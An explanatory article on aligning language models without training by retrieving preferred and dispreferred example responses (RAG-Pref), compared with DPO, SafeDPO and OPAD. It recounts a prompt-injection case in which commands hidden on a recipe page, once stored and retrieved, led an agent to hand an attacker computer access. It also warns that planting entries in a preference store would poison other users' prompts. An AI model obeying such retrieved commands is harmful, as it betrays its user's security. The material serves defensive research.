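# Training-free preference alignment by retrieving preferred and dispreferred responses

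## Preference data, in-context learning and retrieval

Training-free preference alignment by retrieval steers a large language model towards the answers people prefer without changing the model. A search program searches a collection of good and bad example responses for those closest to the user's request. It adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before answering, with an instruction to follow the good examples and avoid the bad ones. The best-known such method is RAG-Pref, which John Halloran of the American defence contractor Leidos first described in May 2025.

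Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports several responses to one request from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, acting as an agent with tools for reading and changing files. The user politely asked to see the logs of some server software because they might hold "useful credential hints". A copy of the model that Halloran had trained to refuse such requests still replied that it would be happy to help. With retrieved examples in its prompt, the same copy refused, citing the security risk. The examples had a weaker effect on a copy without that training, which mentioned security but still offered to search the directories.

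### Preference pairs and how they train a model

The data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred, and is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt and the subscripts stand for winner and loser.

Preference labels come from several sources. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets including HH-RLHF, about 170,000 chats in which a person marked the better of two replies, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the responses. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) used votes, taking the highest- and lowest-rated answers to questions on StackExchange and Reddit as good and bad examples. They also tried using a model's own unaided answer as the bad example.

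Gao and Das caution that a "negative" response is one that a particular audience likes less, and it need not be wrong or unacceptable. The difference between the two responses in a pair therefore varies a good deal. Two answers to a cooking question may differ mainly in tone, whereas in Halloran's safety data one response to a harmful request is a refusal and the other carries out the attack.

Developers normally use such pairs to adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a separate reward model to score responses, assuming that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far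 from the original model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known fact about the penalised problem: its best solution is the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward. One can turn that relation round and write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that quantity cancels when one takes the difference between their rewards. This leaves an objective that needs only the pairs and two copies of the language model:

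$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before training. So $\rho_w$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made the preferred response, and $\rho_l$ measures the same for the dispreferred one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all preference pairs. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how closely the objective ties the model to the reference. Training adjusts the weights to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$.

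At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the dispreferred one, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ maps this to 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Each training step raises the likelihood of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones, with more weight on pairs the model still misranks. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this extra weight, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's practical advantages over RLHF.

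An annotator may prefer a dangerous response because they find it more helpful. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each response safe or unsafe and edits the pairs before training. It keeps a pair if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the preferred one is unsafe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It also subtracts a fixed margin from the quantity inside $\sigma$ whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, so training has to push the two further apart to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimal solution.

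### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt its output to examples in its prompt without any weight update, which is called in-context learning. The clearest explanation of why this might replace some training concerns models that have never been trained in conversation and have only learned to continue text from the internet. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, points out that web pages often list a question among other questions with no answer beneath it, so such a model may reasonably respond to a question with more questions. Han therefore used a prompt template containing a series of questions, each followed by the words "Here's an example answer" and an answer. The prompt ends with the user's question and the same words, so that an answer is the natural continuation.

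This approach rests on a conjecture called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its abilities during initial training on large amounts of text and that later tuning only helps it use them in conversation. If that is roughly right, a few well-chosen examples could partly replace tuning. They probably can't replace it entirely, since *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that fine-tuned models still performed better in most comparisons.

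A developer can write a fixed set of examples that suits every request reasonably well, or have a program select different examples for each request. To select them, the program needs to measure how similar two texts are, which it can do using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, produced by a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The program computes embeddings for everything in the store in advance. When a request arrives, the program computes its embedding, measures the distance to each stored embedding, and returns the $k$ nearest items. The first RAG-Pref experiments, in *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), used a small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

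One of Han's test requests asked for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each. Of the five closest prompts in Han's collection, four asked for poems on unrelated subjects, such as an angry banana, and one asked about the boiling points of elements. None of the five asked for a poem about elements, but in its better attempts the model wrote rhyming verse about them. The search finds prompts that are similar in subject and form. It doesn't measure whether people liked a response, so a preference-retrieval system has to get that information from the preference labels in its data.

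Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a database for text relevant to a request and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. It usually supplies facts the model lacks, such as those in a company's internal documents. Halloran's RAG-Pref instead retrieves examples of conduct from a preference store, a searchable database with a preferred and a dispreferred side. If the dispreferred side is empty, the procedure reduces to good-only retrieval, which Halloran calls standard or vanilla RAG.

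### Weights, tokens and prompts

A developer can change a language model's behavior by changing its weights, how it chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word), or its prompt. RLHF, DPO and SafeDPO change the weights. Gao and colleagues similarly divide training-free methods into those that work on the model's input and those that work on its output.

The output group also includes methods that act only on finished text. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines inference-time alignment as steering a model while it runs, without updating its parameters. It treats sampling several answers, scoring them and selecting among them as the standard framework. The scoring often requires a trained reward model.

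*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents OPAD, the main example of token-level intervention. Halloran uses it as the chief training-free rival to RAG-Pref. OPAD relies on a written principle, such as an instruction to behave like an experienced researcher, and requires no example responses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues began by observing that models often follow such instructions only partly. In their example, a model prompted to act as a charismatic poet gave a plain, direct answer.

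OPAD runs the model twice for every token, once with the principle in the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference:

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \sum_{t'=t-1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t'} \mid x, c, y_{<t'})}{\pi_\theta(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}$$

In this formula, $c$ is the principle, $y_t$ is a candidate for the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The reward $r$ takes the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability with the principle and without it, and sums this over the current and previous positions. $Z$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As the formula is written, the previous token's term is the same for every candidate and cancels in the rescaling, so of the two ratios, only the current token's affects the result.

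Suppose "moonlit" has a probability of 0.2 and "bright" 0.4 under the poet principle, and 0.05 and 0.5 without it. The principle makes "moonlit" four times as likely and "bright" somewhat less likely, but "bright" is still the more likely word. With $\beta$ at 1, OPAD multiplies each word's probability under the principle by the ratio of that probability to the one without the principle. This gives 0.8 for "moonlit" and 0.32 for "bright" before rescaling, so "moonlit" becomes much the more likely word. With $\beta$ at 2, the scores are 0.40 and about 0.36. A larger $\beta$ keeps the output closer to what the prompt alone would produce.

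OPAD uses the same form that DPO starts from, a reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of a reward. DPO trains the model's weights to produce the resulting distribution, while OPAD recomputes it at every token.

Zhu and colleagues state that, for OPAD to apply, the model must already know enough to answer the request but fall short when simply given the principle. They also note that generation takes about twice as long and that strict adherence to a principle can make the output rigid or formulaic. OPAD needs access to the model's token probabilities and control over how tokens are chosen, which customers of commercial models often lack.

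### What the prompt offers and where it may fail

Preference retrieval changes only the prompt. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists simplicity and broad applicability as the strengths of such methods, which work as easily on closed commercial models as on open ones. Their weaknesses are that prompt length is limited and that a few examples may not generalise to different situations.

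Han also argues that retrieval is more flexible than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for several styles or policies means training several sets of weights in advance and deciding how many servers to give each. With retrieval, every server holds the same weights, and two requests in the same batch can follow different styles or policies. Retrieval is also more transparent, because developers can read the handful of examples that influenced an answer. They can delete or rewrite a bad example, whereas the effect of a single training pair is hard to find in a model's weights.

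Han's results include a case where reading the retrieved examples was useful. When a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The two closest stored prompts, one of them a request for a dirty joke, were answered with refusals, while the next three were innocuous and had helpful answers. Han guesses that the mixed examples led to the mixed behaviour. A single case cannot establish that, but Han needed to see the examples to form the guess.

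Those examples were all meant to be imitated. The main doubt about the method comes from adding dispreferred responses, since a model may ignore a bad example or copy it. In-context learning works by continuing the pattern in the prompt, and a bad response is part of that prompt. Gao and Das concede that language models may struggle to understand negative instruction, although they report that their negative examples helped. Gao and colleagues are more sceptical. They discuss a training method that places a good and a bad response together in the context, and judge that such prompting is not enough to make a model recognise the distinction people are drawing, which is why most researchers act on the probabilities directly. Halloran accepts that copying is a danger when retrieval returns examples of attacks without refusals, since the model may treat the attacks as behaviour to follow. To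 address this, RAG-Pref supplies both preferred and dispreferred responses, with an instruction about which is which.

The DPO formula has a minus sign in front of the dispreferred response's term, so training lowers that response's probability relative to the preferred one's. A prompt has no equivalent, so whether the model avoids or imitates a dispreferred example depends on how it responds to the example's label and the accompanying instruction.

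## How a preference-retrieval system is built and what it costs to run

A developer can build a preference-retrieval system with standard software for retrieval-augmented generation.

### From preference pairs to a prompt

The developer first splits the preference pairs into a set of preferred responses, which Halloran writes as $\mathcal{D}^w$, and a set of dispreferred responses, $\mathcal{D}^l$. The developer then runs each response through an embedding model, $e$, and stores the resulting embeddings in two vector databases, one for each set. A vector database is designed to find the stored embeddings closest to a new one.

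The program then goes through five steps for each request $x$:

1. It computes the request's embedding, $e(x)$.
2. It ranks the preferred responses by the distance between their embeddings and $e(x)$, and keeps the $k$ nearest, $\mathcal{Z}^w$.
3. It does the same with the dispreferred responses and keeps the $k$ nearest of those, $\mathcal{Z}^l$.
4. It writes an instruction to follow the first set and avoid the second, and adds the instruction and both sets to the prompt.
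5. The language model reads the prompt and answers the request.

Halloran writes the probability of a response $y$, given the request $x$ and the examples, as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{Z}^w \succ \mathcal{Z}^l)$. Here the symbol $\succ$, which normally means "is preferred to", is shorthand for the written instruction in step 4.

The published template begins with the sentence "Base your response as closely as possible to the following preferred examples." The second sentence is an instruction to avoid responding like the dispreferred examples, and the two groups follow under separate headings. The whole template goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. For good-only retrieval, Halloran removes the second sentence and the dispreferred group. The two methods therefore differ in the number of examples and the length of the prompt,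 as well as in whether bad examples are included.

RAG-Pref works with standard software for running language models because the model generates its answer in the ordinary way. OPAD instead alters the probability of each token, and Halloran could not get it to work with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, even after extensive debugging.

### The software

Halloran published the parts list in 2025, and the 2026 experiments used the same components and settings.

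| Part | Choice | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database | ChromaDB 1.0.8 | Stores embeddings with their texts and finds the nearest ones |
| Connecting library | LangChain 0.1.9 | Links the database, the prompt template and the language model |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Converts a text into 384 numbers |
| Distance measure | Euclidean | Determines which stored texts count as nearest |
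| Chunk size | 256 | Sets the maximum length of the pieces into which the program cuts stored texts |
| Chunk overlap | 10 | Sets how much text neighbouring pieces share |

Two of these choices are the database's defaults. Chroma's *Embedding Functions* lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the default embedding model, and Chroma's default distance measure is squared Euclidean distance, which ranks results in the same order as Euclidean distance. This supports Halloran's description of RAG-Pref as something a developer can assemble from off-the-shelf packages. It also means that the published results come from a generic search, which a developer might improve by choosing an embedding model suited to preference data.

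The embedding model is very small. A Hugging Face user who hosts a copy, priyaganesh2050, in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists about 22.7 million parameters, roughly 600 times fewer than a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model also scales every embedding to a length of one, which makes the choice of distance measure less important than it looks. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them,

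$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

When all embeddings have the same length, the Euclidean distance between two of them depends only on the angle, so it gives the same search ranking as cosine similarity, the other common measure. If their lengths vary, the rankings can differ. Chroma Cookbook therefore recommends scaling such embeddings to length one before storing them.

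Chroma builds a graph with several layers so that it doesn't have to compare a request with every stored item. Each layer contains more items than the one above, with links between items that lie close together. According to Chroma, a search starts at the top, moves from item to item towards the request, and then descends to refine the result. This is fast even with millions of items, although it can occasionally miss the nearest one. Halloran's safety data are far smaller, with 4,410 pairs, or 8,820 responses. If each response were stored in one piece, the embeddings would take up about 13.5 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a computer could compare a request with all of them almost instantly.

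### A worked retrieval

Suppose a gardening service stores three preference pairs and a user asks, "How often should I water potted basil?" Real embeddings have 384 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The request's embedding is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. The table gives invented embeddings for the six stored responses and their distances from the request.

| Question in the original pair | Side | Stored response | Embedding | Distance |
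|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I look after basil indoors? | Preferred | Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |
| How often should I water a cactus? | Preferred | Every two or three weeks in summer. | (1, 0) | 0.63 |
| What can I do with leftover basil? | Preferred | Blend it with oil, nuts and cheese to make pesto. | (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| How do I look after basil indoors? | Dispreferred | It depends on the conditions. | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.63 |
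| How often should I water a cactus? | Dispreferred | Watering is a very important part of plant care, and many owners wonder how often to do it. | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.36 |
| What can I do with leftover basil? | Dispreferred | Lots of things! | (-0.6, 0.8) | 1.41 |

For the first response, the differences between the two embeddings are 0.2 and -0.2. Their squares add up to 0.08, and the square root of that is 0.28. With $k = 1$, the program takes the nearest response from each side and writes a system prompt along these lines:

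> Follow the preferred example as closely as possible. Do not answer in the manner of the dispreferred example.
>
> **Preferred examples**
>
> Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days.
>
> **Dispreferred examples**
>
> Watering is a very important part of plant care, and many owners wonder how often to do it.

The user's question follows as a separate message. If the model uses the prompt well, its answer will give a definite interval and omit the general remarks. The prompt doesn't explain what is wrong with the second example, so the model has to infer that it is too vague.

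The good example comes from the question about basil and the bad one from the question about cacti, because the program searches the preferred and dispreferred responses separately and does not check whether the results come from the same question.

### What the two databases have held

RAG-Pref first appeared in a paper mainly about attacks on AI agents, as one of two defences; the other was DPO training. The agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Halloran put a vegan chili recipe on a web page, hid commands for an agent at the bottom, and asked Anthropic's Claude Desktop to save the page in a Chroma database. When the user later asked Claude to look up "MCP", it retrieved the commands and carried them out, which gave the attacker access to the computer.

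The attack used the same kind of database as the defence, and both work because retrieved text influences what a model does. Anyone running a preference store therefore has to control who can add to it. An attacker who inserted a "preferred" response would be writing instructions into other users' prompts.

In May 2026 the method became the main subject of a paper, *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, and Halloran released code and data for it. The 2026 programme of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has two entries for the paper, with different abstracts. By September, Halloran had changed the title to *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The 2026 work adds a formal algorithm, a mathematical argument, comparisons with SafeDPO and OPAD, and tests on general conversation.

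The description of the store's contents also changed. In 2025, Halloran described the preferred side as benign requests to an agent and the dispreferred side as falsely benign attacks, which are harmful requests worded without the usual signs of harm. A new request would therefore retrieve similar requests, some marked as acceptable and some as attacks. Neither side contained an example of a refusal, so the model had to infer that it should refuse requests resembling the dispreferred ones, which is closer to classifying requests than to imitating a good answer.

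The 2026 algorithm stores responses. Because the preferred response to an attack is a refusal, the preferred side contains refusals as well as helpful answers. Halloran made pairs of this kind for DPO training in 2025. For each attack, the preferred response was a fixed refusal message and the dispreferred one consisted of the attack commands. For each benign request, the preferred response used the right tool and the dispreferred one used its opposite, such as writing to a file when the user had asked to read it. A store built from these pairs would mix refusals with correct tool use on the preferred side, and attacks with tool errors on the dispreferred side.

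It is less certain that the 2026 safety experiments used such a store. Halloran's appendix describes the databases as made from "the preference pairs from the TB and FBA training sets", where TB stands for truly benign and FBA for falsely benign attack. That could mean the preferred and dispreferred responses from all the pairs, or it could mean the 2025 arrangement, with benign material on one side and attacks on the other. Halloran's explanation of why good-only retrieval can be unsafe refers to a lack of "contrastive refusal examples", which fits the first reading better. Anyone reproducing the results should check the released code before building a store, because the two arrangements would retrieve very different examples.

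### Matching requests with responses

Comparing a request with stored responses works reasonably well when an answer repeats the subject of its question. For example, the embedding of an answer about watering basil is likely to be close to that of a question on the same topic. The training data for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also includes many question-answer pairs, which should help.

Refusals are more difficult. If the preferred side contains the same refusal message 1,035 times, once for each attack in Halloran's training data, every copy has the same embedding and is equally far from any given request. With $k = 2$, the setting in the agent experiments, the search returns two copies if no other preferred response is closer, one if exactly one other response is closer, and none if two or more are. At least 1,033 copies therefore have no effect on the prompt.

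In these data, the preferred responses to benign requests all concern work with files, while a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" does not mention files, logs or passwords. A disguised attack that asks to see some logs would therefore probably lie closer to several of those benign-request responses than to the refusal. The program would then retrieve examples of ordinary compliance as the behaviour to follow, and any warning would have to come from the dispreferred responses. This is a prediction based on how the search works, and the distances in a particular store could differ.

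The opposite error can also occur when a harmless request lies closest to the refusal message, because the model is then prompted to base its answer on a refusal. Halloran found in 2025 that models using RAG-Pref still accepted nearly all benign test requests. But the preferred side in those tests contained benign requests, so the result doesn't show what happens when it also contains refusals.

One remedy is to write more specific refusals. A refusal such as "I can't search the server logs for credentials without the owner's permission" shares its subject with the request it refuses, so a search for similar requests is more likely to find it. It also shows the model the objection. The developer would need to write hundreds of these refusals or have a language model write them, whereas a fixed message requires no extra work.

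Another remedy is to search the stored requests and return the responses attached to them, as Han's good-only system did. For a disguised attack, the program would then retrieve the most similar known attacks with their refusals, and it would no longer matter that the refusals are identical. In the gardening example, the closest stored question would presumably be the one about looking after basil indoors. The program would retrieve both answers to that question, so the model would receive the advice about dry soil alongside "It depends on the conditions."

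One advantage of searching the responses is that the developer doesn't need complete pairs. A company might have a thousand good replies to customers and forty complaints about bad ones, but no question for which it has both. It could still put the good replies in one set and the bad ones in another. To search by request, it would at least need to know which question each reply answered.

### Chunks, pairs, order and k

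Before storing a long text, the program cuts it into chunks, partly because embedding models can only take in a limited amount of text. According to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page, the model is meant for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it ignores anything beyond 256 word pieces (words or parts of words). A long answer stored whole would be searchable only by its opening.

Halloran gives the chunk size as 256 without a unit. LangChain's usual text splitters count characters by default, and 256 characters is about 45 words. If the unit is tokens, a chunk can contain around 190 words, and 256 matches the embedding model's limit. In either case, neighbouring chunks share ten units, so a 700-unit text cut strictly by length would become three chunks covering units 1 to 256, 247 to 502 and 493 to 700.

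Chunking has little effect on short texts. Halloran's example, a polite request to see the server logs, is only about 120 characters long and would fit into one chunk even on the smaller reading of the chunk size. Chunking matters more in the general conversation experiments, where the store contained answers from UltraFeedback, many of them several paragraphs long.

An annotator's preference applies to a whole answer, but the prompt may include only a chunk of it. Suppose an annotator rejected a recipe because its last step would leave the chicken undercooked. The program may retrieve the first chunk, a good list of ingredients, and the prompt will present it as something to avoid. Chunking is less of a problem for faults of style, since a pompous answer is usually pompous throughout. Several chunks of one long answer can also fill all $k$ places for preferred or dispreferred responses.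 A developer can avoid both problems by using the chunks only for the search and putting the whole response in the prompt, but long responses would make the prompt much longer.

Halloran presents the separation of paired responses as a difference from DPO, which learns from two responses to the same prompt. RAG-Pref instead works with sets of responses, which can show the model several ways of being right or wrong. But two responses to the same question differ mainly in whatever made the annotator prefer one, while responses to different questions also differ in subject, length and format. If all the preferred examples are about basil and the dispreferred ones about cacti, the model cannot reliably tell that the subject is irrelevant. More examples on each side make such a coincidence less likely.

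Halloran's template puts the dispreferred examples last, directly before the user's message. Language models are often sensitive to the order of examples, and text near the end of a prompt can have more influence. This order is riskier if the model tends to copy what it has just read, but it might also make the warning more prominent. A developer could easily test the effect by running the same requests with the two groups swapped.

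In the 2026 experiments, Halloran used $k = 2$ for agent safety and $k = 8$ for general conversation, which put four and sixteen retrieved items in each prompt, respectively. A larger $k$ gives the model more examples to infer a pattern from, but each additional item is less similar to the request. If the chunks are 256 tokens long, the retrieved text is at most about 1,000 tokens with $k = 2$ and 4,100 with $k = 8$. If they are 256 characters long, it is about a quarter of that. Halloran systematically varied mostly DPO training settings, such as the loss function and the number of passes through the data, so the results do not show how much the choice of $k$ matters.

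### Time and memory

Halloran measured the costs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. The test ran on one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Halloran used the 4,410 preference pairs both to train the model with DPO and to fill the RAG-Pref store. In each test run, the model answered the 115 attack requests reserved for testing. For each method, Halloran processed as many requests at once as the card's memory allowed. The published code for OPAD could handle only one request at a time, so Halloran rewrote it to make the comparison fair.

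| Method | Preparation or training (hours) | One test run (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| RAG-Pref | 0.0017 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| OPAD | 0 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Building the RAG-Pref databases took about six seconds (0.0017 hours), some 7,800 times faster than DPO training. The gap is this large because the small embedding model processes each text once, whereas DPO passed the data through a 14-billion-parameter model fifteen times and updated that model along the way. Halloran's DPO training already used QLoRA, which needs far less memory than adjusting all the weights because it compresses the original weights and trains only a small number of additional ones.

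A DPO-trained model uses an ordinary prompt and runs at ordinary speed, so its 1.4 hours are a fair baseline for the other two methods. RAG-Pref took 29% longer than DPO and used 31% more memory. Searching the databases can account for very little of this, and most of it probably comes from the longer prompt, which the model has to process and keep in memory while it writes. Answer length may also have contributed, because the three methods led to different numbers of refusals, and a one-sentence refusal takes less time to generate than an explanation of how to carry out the request.

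OPAD took nearly four times as long as the DPO-trained model, although its developers had estimated that it roughly doubles generation time. Memory may explain some of the difference, because a graphics card works much more efficiently when it has room to process many requests at once. The memory figures in the table are too small to include the model itself, whose 14 billion weights occupy 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they must refer to working memory. Halloran describes them as per batch in the table and per instance in the text. If they are per instance, and 20 gigabytes of the card remain free after loading the model, there is room for 15 requests at once with DPO, 11 with RAG-Pref and only 2 with OPAD.

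### When training becomes cheaper

RAG-Pref saves 13.3 hours at the start and then costs an additional 0.4 hours in every test run. After $n$ runs, the total times are equal when

$$0.0017 + 1.8\,n = 13.3 + 1.4\,n, \qquad n = \frac{13.3 - 0.0017}{0.4} \approx 33 .$$

The break-even point of 33 runs, at 115 requests each, is about 3,800 requests. In the refusal tests, Halloran had each model answer every request ten times. If the timed run also used ten answers per request, the break-even point is about 38,000 answers. A research group trying out a safety policy may never reach that number, while a popular commercial service would pass it within hours. OPAD breaks even with DPO after little more than three runs, because each OPAD run takes four hours longer than a DPO run.

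The figure of 33 is approximate. Halloran's times are rounded to a tenth of an hour, so the true difference per run could be between 0.3 and 0.5 hours, which puts the break-even point between 27 and 44 runs. Halloran also reports that training converged well within the fifteen passes. If five had been enough, training would have taken about 4.4 hours and RAG-Pref would have lost its advantage after 11 runs.

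Retrieval has an advantage when the data changes. Whenever the developer revises the policy or adds a new kind of attack, a DPO-trained model may need another 13.3 hours of training, while RAG-Pref needs a few seconds to embed the new examples. Each retraining restarts the count of 33 runs. A developer who updates the data every day and handles a thousand requests a day would use less computing time with retrieval, however long the system ran.

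The calculation also assumes that a developer uses only one of the two methods. Halloran's best refusal results came from using both, which means paying for both the training and the longer prompts.

Providers of commercial models usually charge for each token in the prompt, so the extra cost depends on how much text is retrieved. At the upper estimate of about 1,000 tokens for $k = 2$, a service with a million requests a day would pay for an extra billion tokens daily. A fixed set of examples of the same length can be cheaper, because many providers process the unchanging start of a prompt once and charge less for reusing it. Retrieved examples rarely qualify for that discount because they differ between requests.

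## What the information-theoretic argument proves

In *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, Halloran proves that preferred and dispreferred examples together provide at least as much information about a model's output as preferred examples alone, and offers this as an explanation of why RAG-Pref makes models refuse more attacks. The inequality is correct, but "information" has a technical meaning here, and a gain in it doesn't imply that the answers improve. Only experiments can show whether a model avoids a bad example or copies it.

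### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the outcome $y$ has probability $p(y)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y) .$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. If a model gives a good answer with probability 0.7 and a bad one otherwise, the entropy is 0.88 bits. It is also 0.88 bits if the probability of a good answer is 0.3, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is good.

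The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ after learning $Z$. The mutual information $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $Z$. A particular value of $Z$ may leave an observer more uncertain, but learning $Z$ never increases uncertainty on average, so mutual information is never negative. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the same average reduction for an observer who already knows $X$.

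Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, $p$, departs from another, $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The divergence of one probability distribution from another is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence of a 70–30 split from a 50–50 split is 0.12 bits. Mutual information is the average of such divergences over the values of $Z$. Each divergence measures how far the probabilities of $Y$ given one value of $Z$ are from its probabilities when $Z$ is unknown.

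### The two theorems

Let $X$ be the request, $Y$ the response, and $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ the retrieved preferred and dispreferred examples, with each set joined into a single text. Halloran treats all four as random and defines

$$\Delta H_{\text{RAG}} = I(Y; Z^w \mid X), \qquad \Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}} = I(Y; Z^w, Z^l \mid X).$$

For someone who already knows the request, $\Delta H_{\text{RAG}}$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the response from learning the preferred examples alone, and $\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}}$ is the average reduction from learning both the preferred and dispreferred examples. Contrastive information is the difference, $\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}} - \Delta H_{\text{RAG}}$.

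According to Theorem 1, contrastive information is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the dispreferred examples add something that the preferred ones don't already convey. The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(Y; Z^w, Z^l \mid X) = I(Y; Z^w \mid X) + I(Y; Z^l \mid X, Z^w).$$

If an observer learns the two sets one after the other, the total reduction in uncertainty is the sum of the two reductions. Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides leaves the last term, which is therefore the contrastive information. This term is a mutual information, so it cannot be negative. It equals zero only if the response is statistically independent of the dispreferred examples given the request and the preferred examples. To rule this out and obtain a strict inequality, Halloran assumes that the model responds to the retrieved text.

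Theorem 2 states that the larger of the two reductions is at least as large as the contrastive information, which adds almost nothing to Theorem 1. By Theorem 1, the larger reduction is RAG-Pref's, and by the chain rule it equals the good-only reduction plus the contrastive information. Neither part is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. For example, if the good-only reduction were 0.5 bits and RAG-Pref's were 0.6 bits, the contrastive information would be 0.1 bits, and Theorem 2 would only mean that 0.6 is at least 0.1.

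### How much the assumption does

Contrastive information is positive exactly when the dispreferred examples affect the output, given everything else in the prompt. Assuming that they do is therefore the same as assuming the strict inequality. The weaker assumption that retrieved text affects the output would not be enough, because the output might depend only on the preferred examples.

The proof also doesn't depend on the added examples being bad. If a developer replaced them with random pages from a railway timetable, and those pages changed the wording of the answers at all, the same steps would show that the pages provided additional information about the output. The inequality would also hold for a template with instructions to imitate the dispreferred examples and avoid the preferred ones.

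The strict inequality also fails for RAG-Pref as published, because a given request to a given store always returns the same examples. Someone who knows the request and the store can work out $Z^w$ and $Z^l$, and so learns nothing from being shown them. All the mutual informations in Theorem 1 are then zero, and the theorem reduces to $0 \ge 0$.

One can restore some randomness by imagining many stores, each built from a different sample of preference data. Contrastive information then measures how much the answers would vary with the bad examples a developer happened to collect. A high value is not obviously desirable, because a developer who wants consistent refusals would prefer every reasonable store to produce the same refusal, which would make the value zero.

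### Good-only retrieval is a separate run

Another way to state Theorem 1 is that conditioning reduces entropy:

$$H(Y \mid X, Z^w, Z^l) \le H(Y \mid X, Z^w).$$

It is easy to read the right-hand side as the uncertainty of good-only retrieval and the whole as a comparison between the two methods. But the probabilities on the right come from averaging RAG-Pref's own behaviour over the dispreferred examples it might have retrieved:

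$$p(y \mid x, z^w) = \sum_{z^l} p(z^l \mid x, z^w)\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z^w \succ z^l).$$

The averaged probabilities above are those of an observer who knows that RAG-Pref is running and has seen the preferred examples but not the dispreferred ones. Retrieving only preferred examples gives the model a different prompt, so its probabilities can be quite different from that average, and the theorem does not limit the difference.

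A small example shows how far the two can diverge. For a given request and preferred example, suppose good-only retrieval gives a good answer with probability 0.7. RAG-Pref adds one of two dispreferred examples, A or B, with equal probability. The model partly copies the added example, so the probability of a good answer falls to 0.5 with A and 0.3 with B.

| Prompt | Probability of a good answer | Entropy (bits) |
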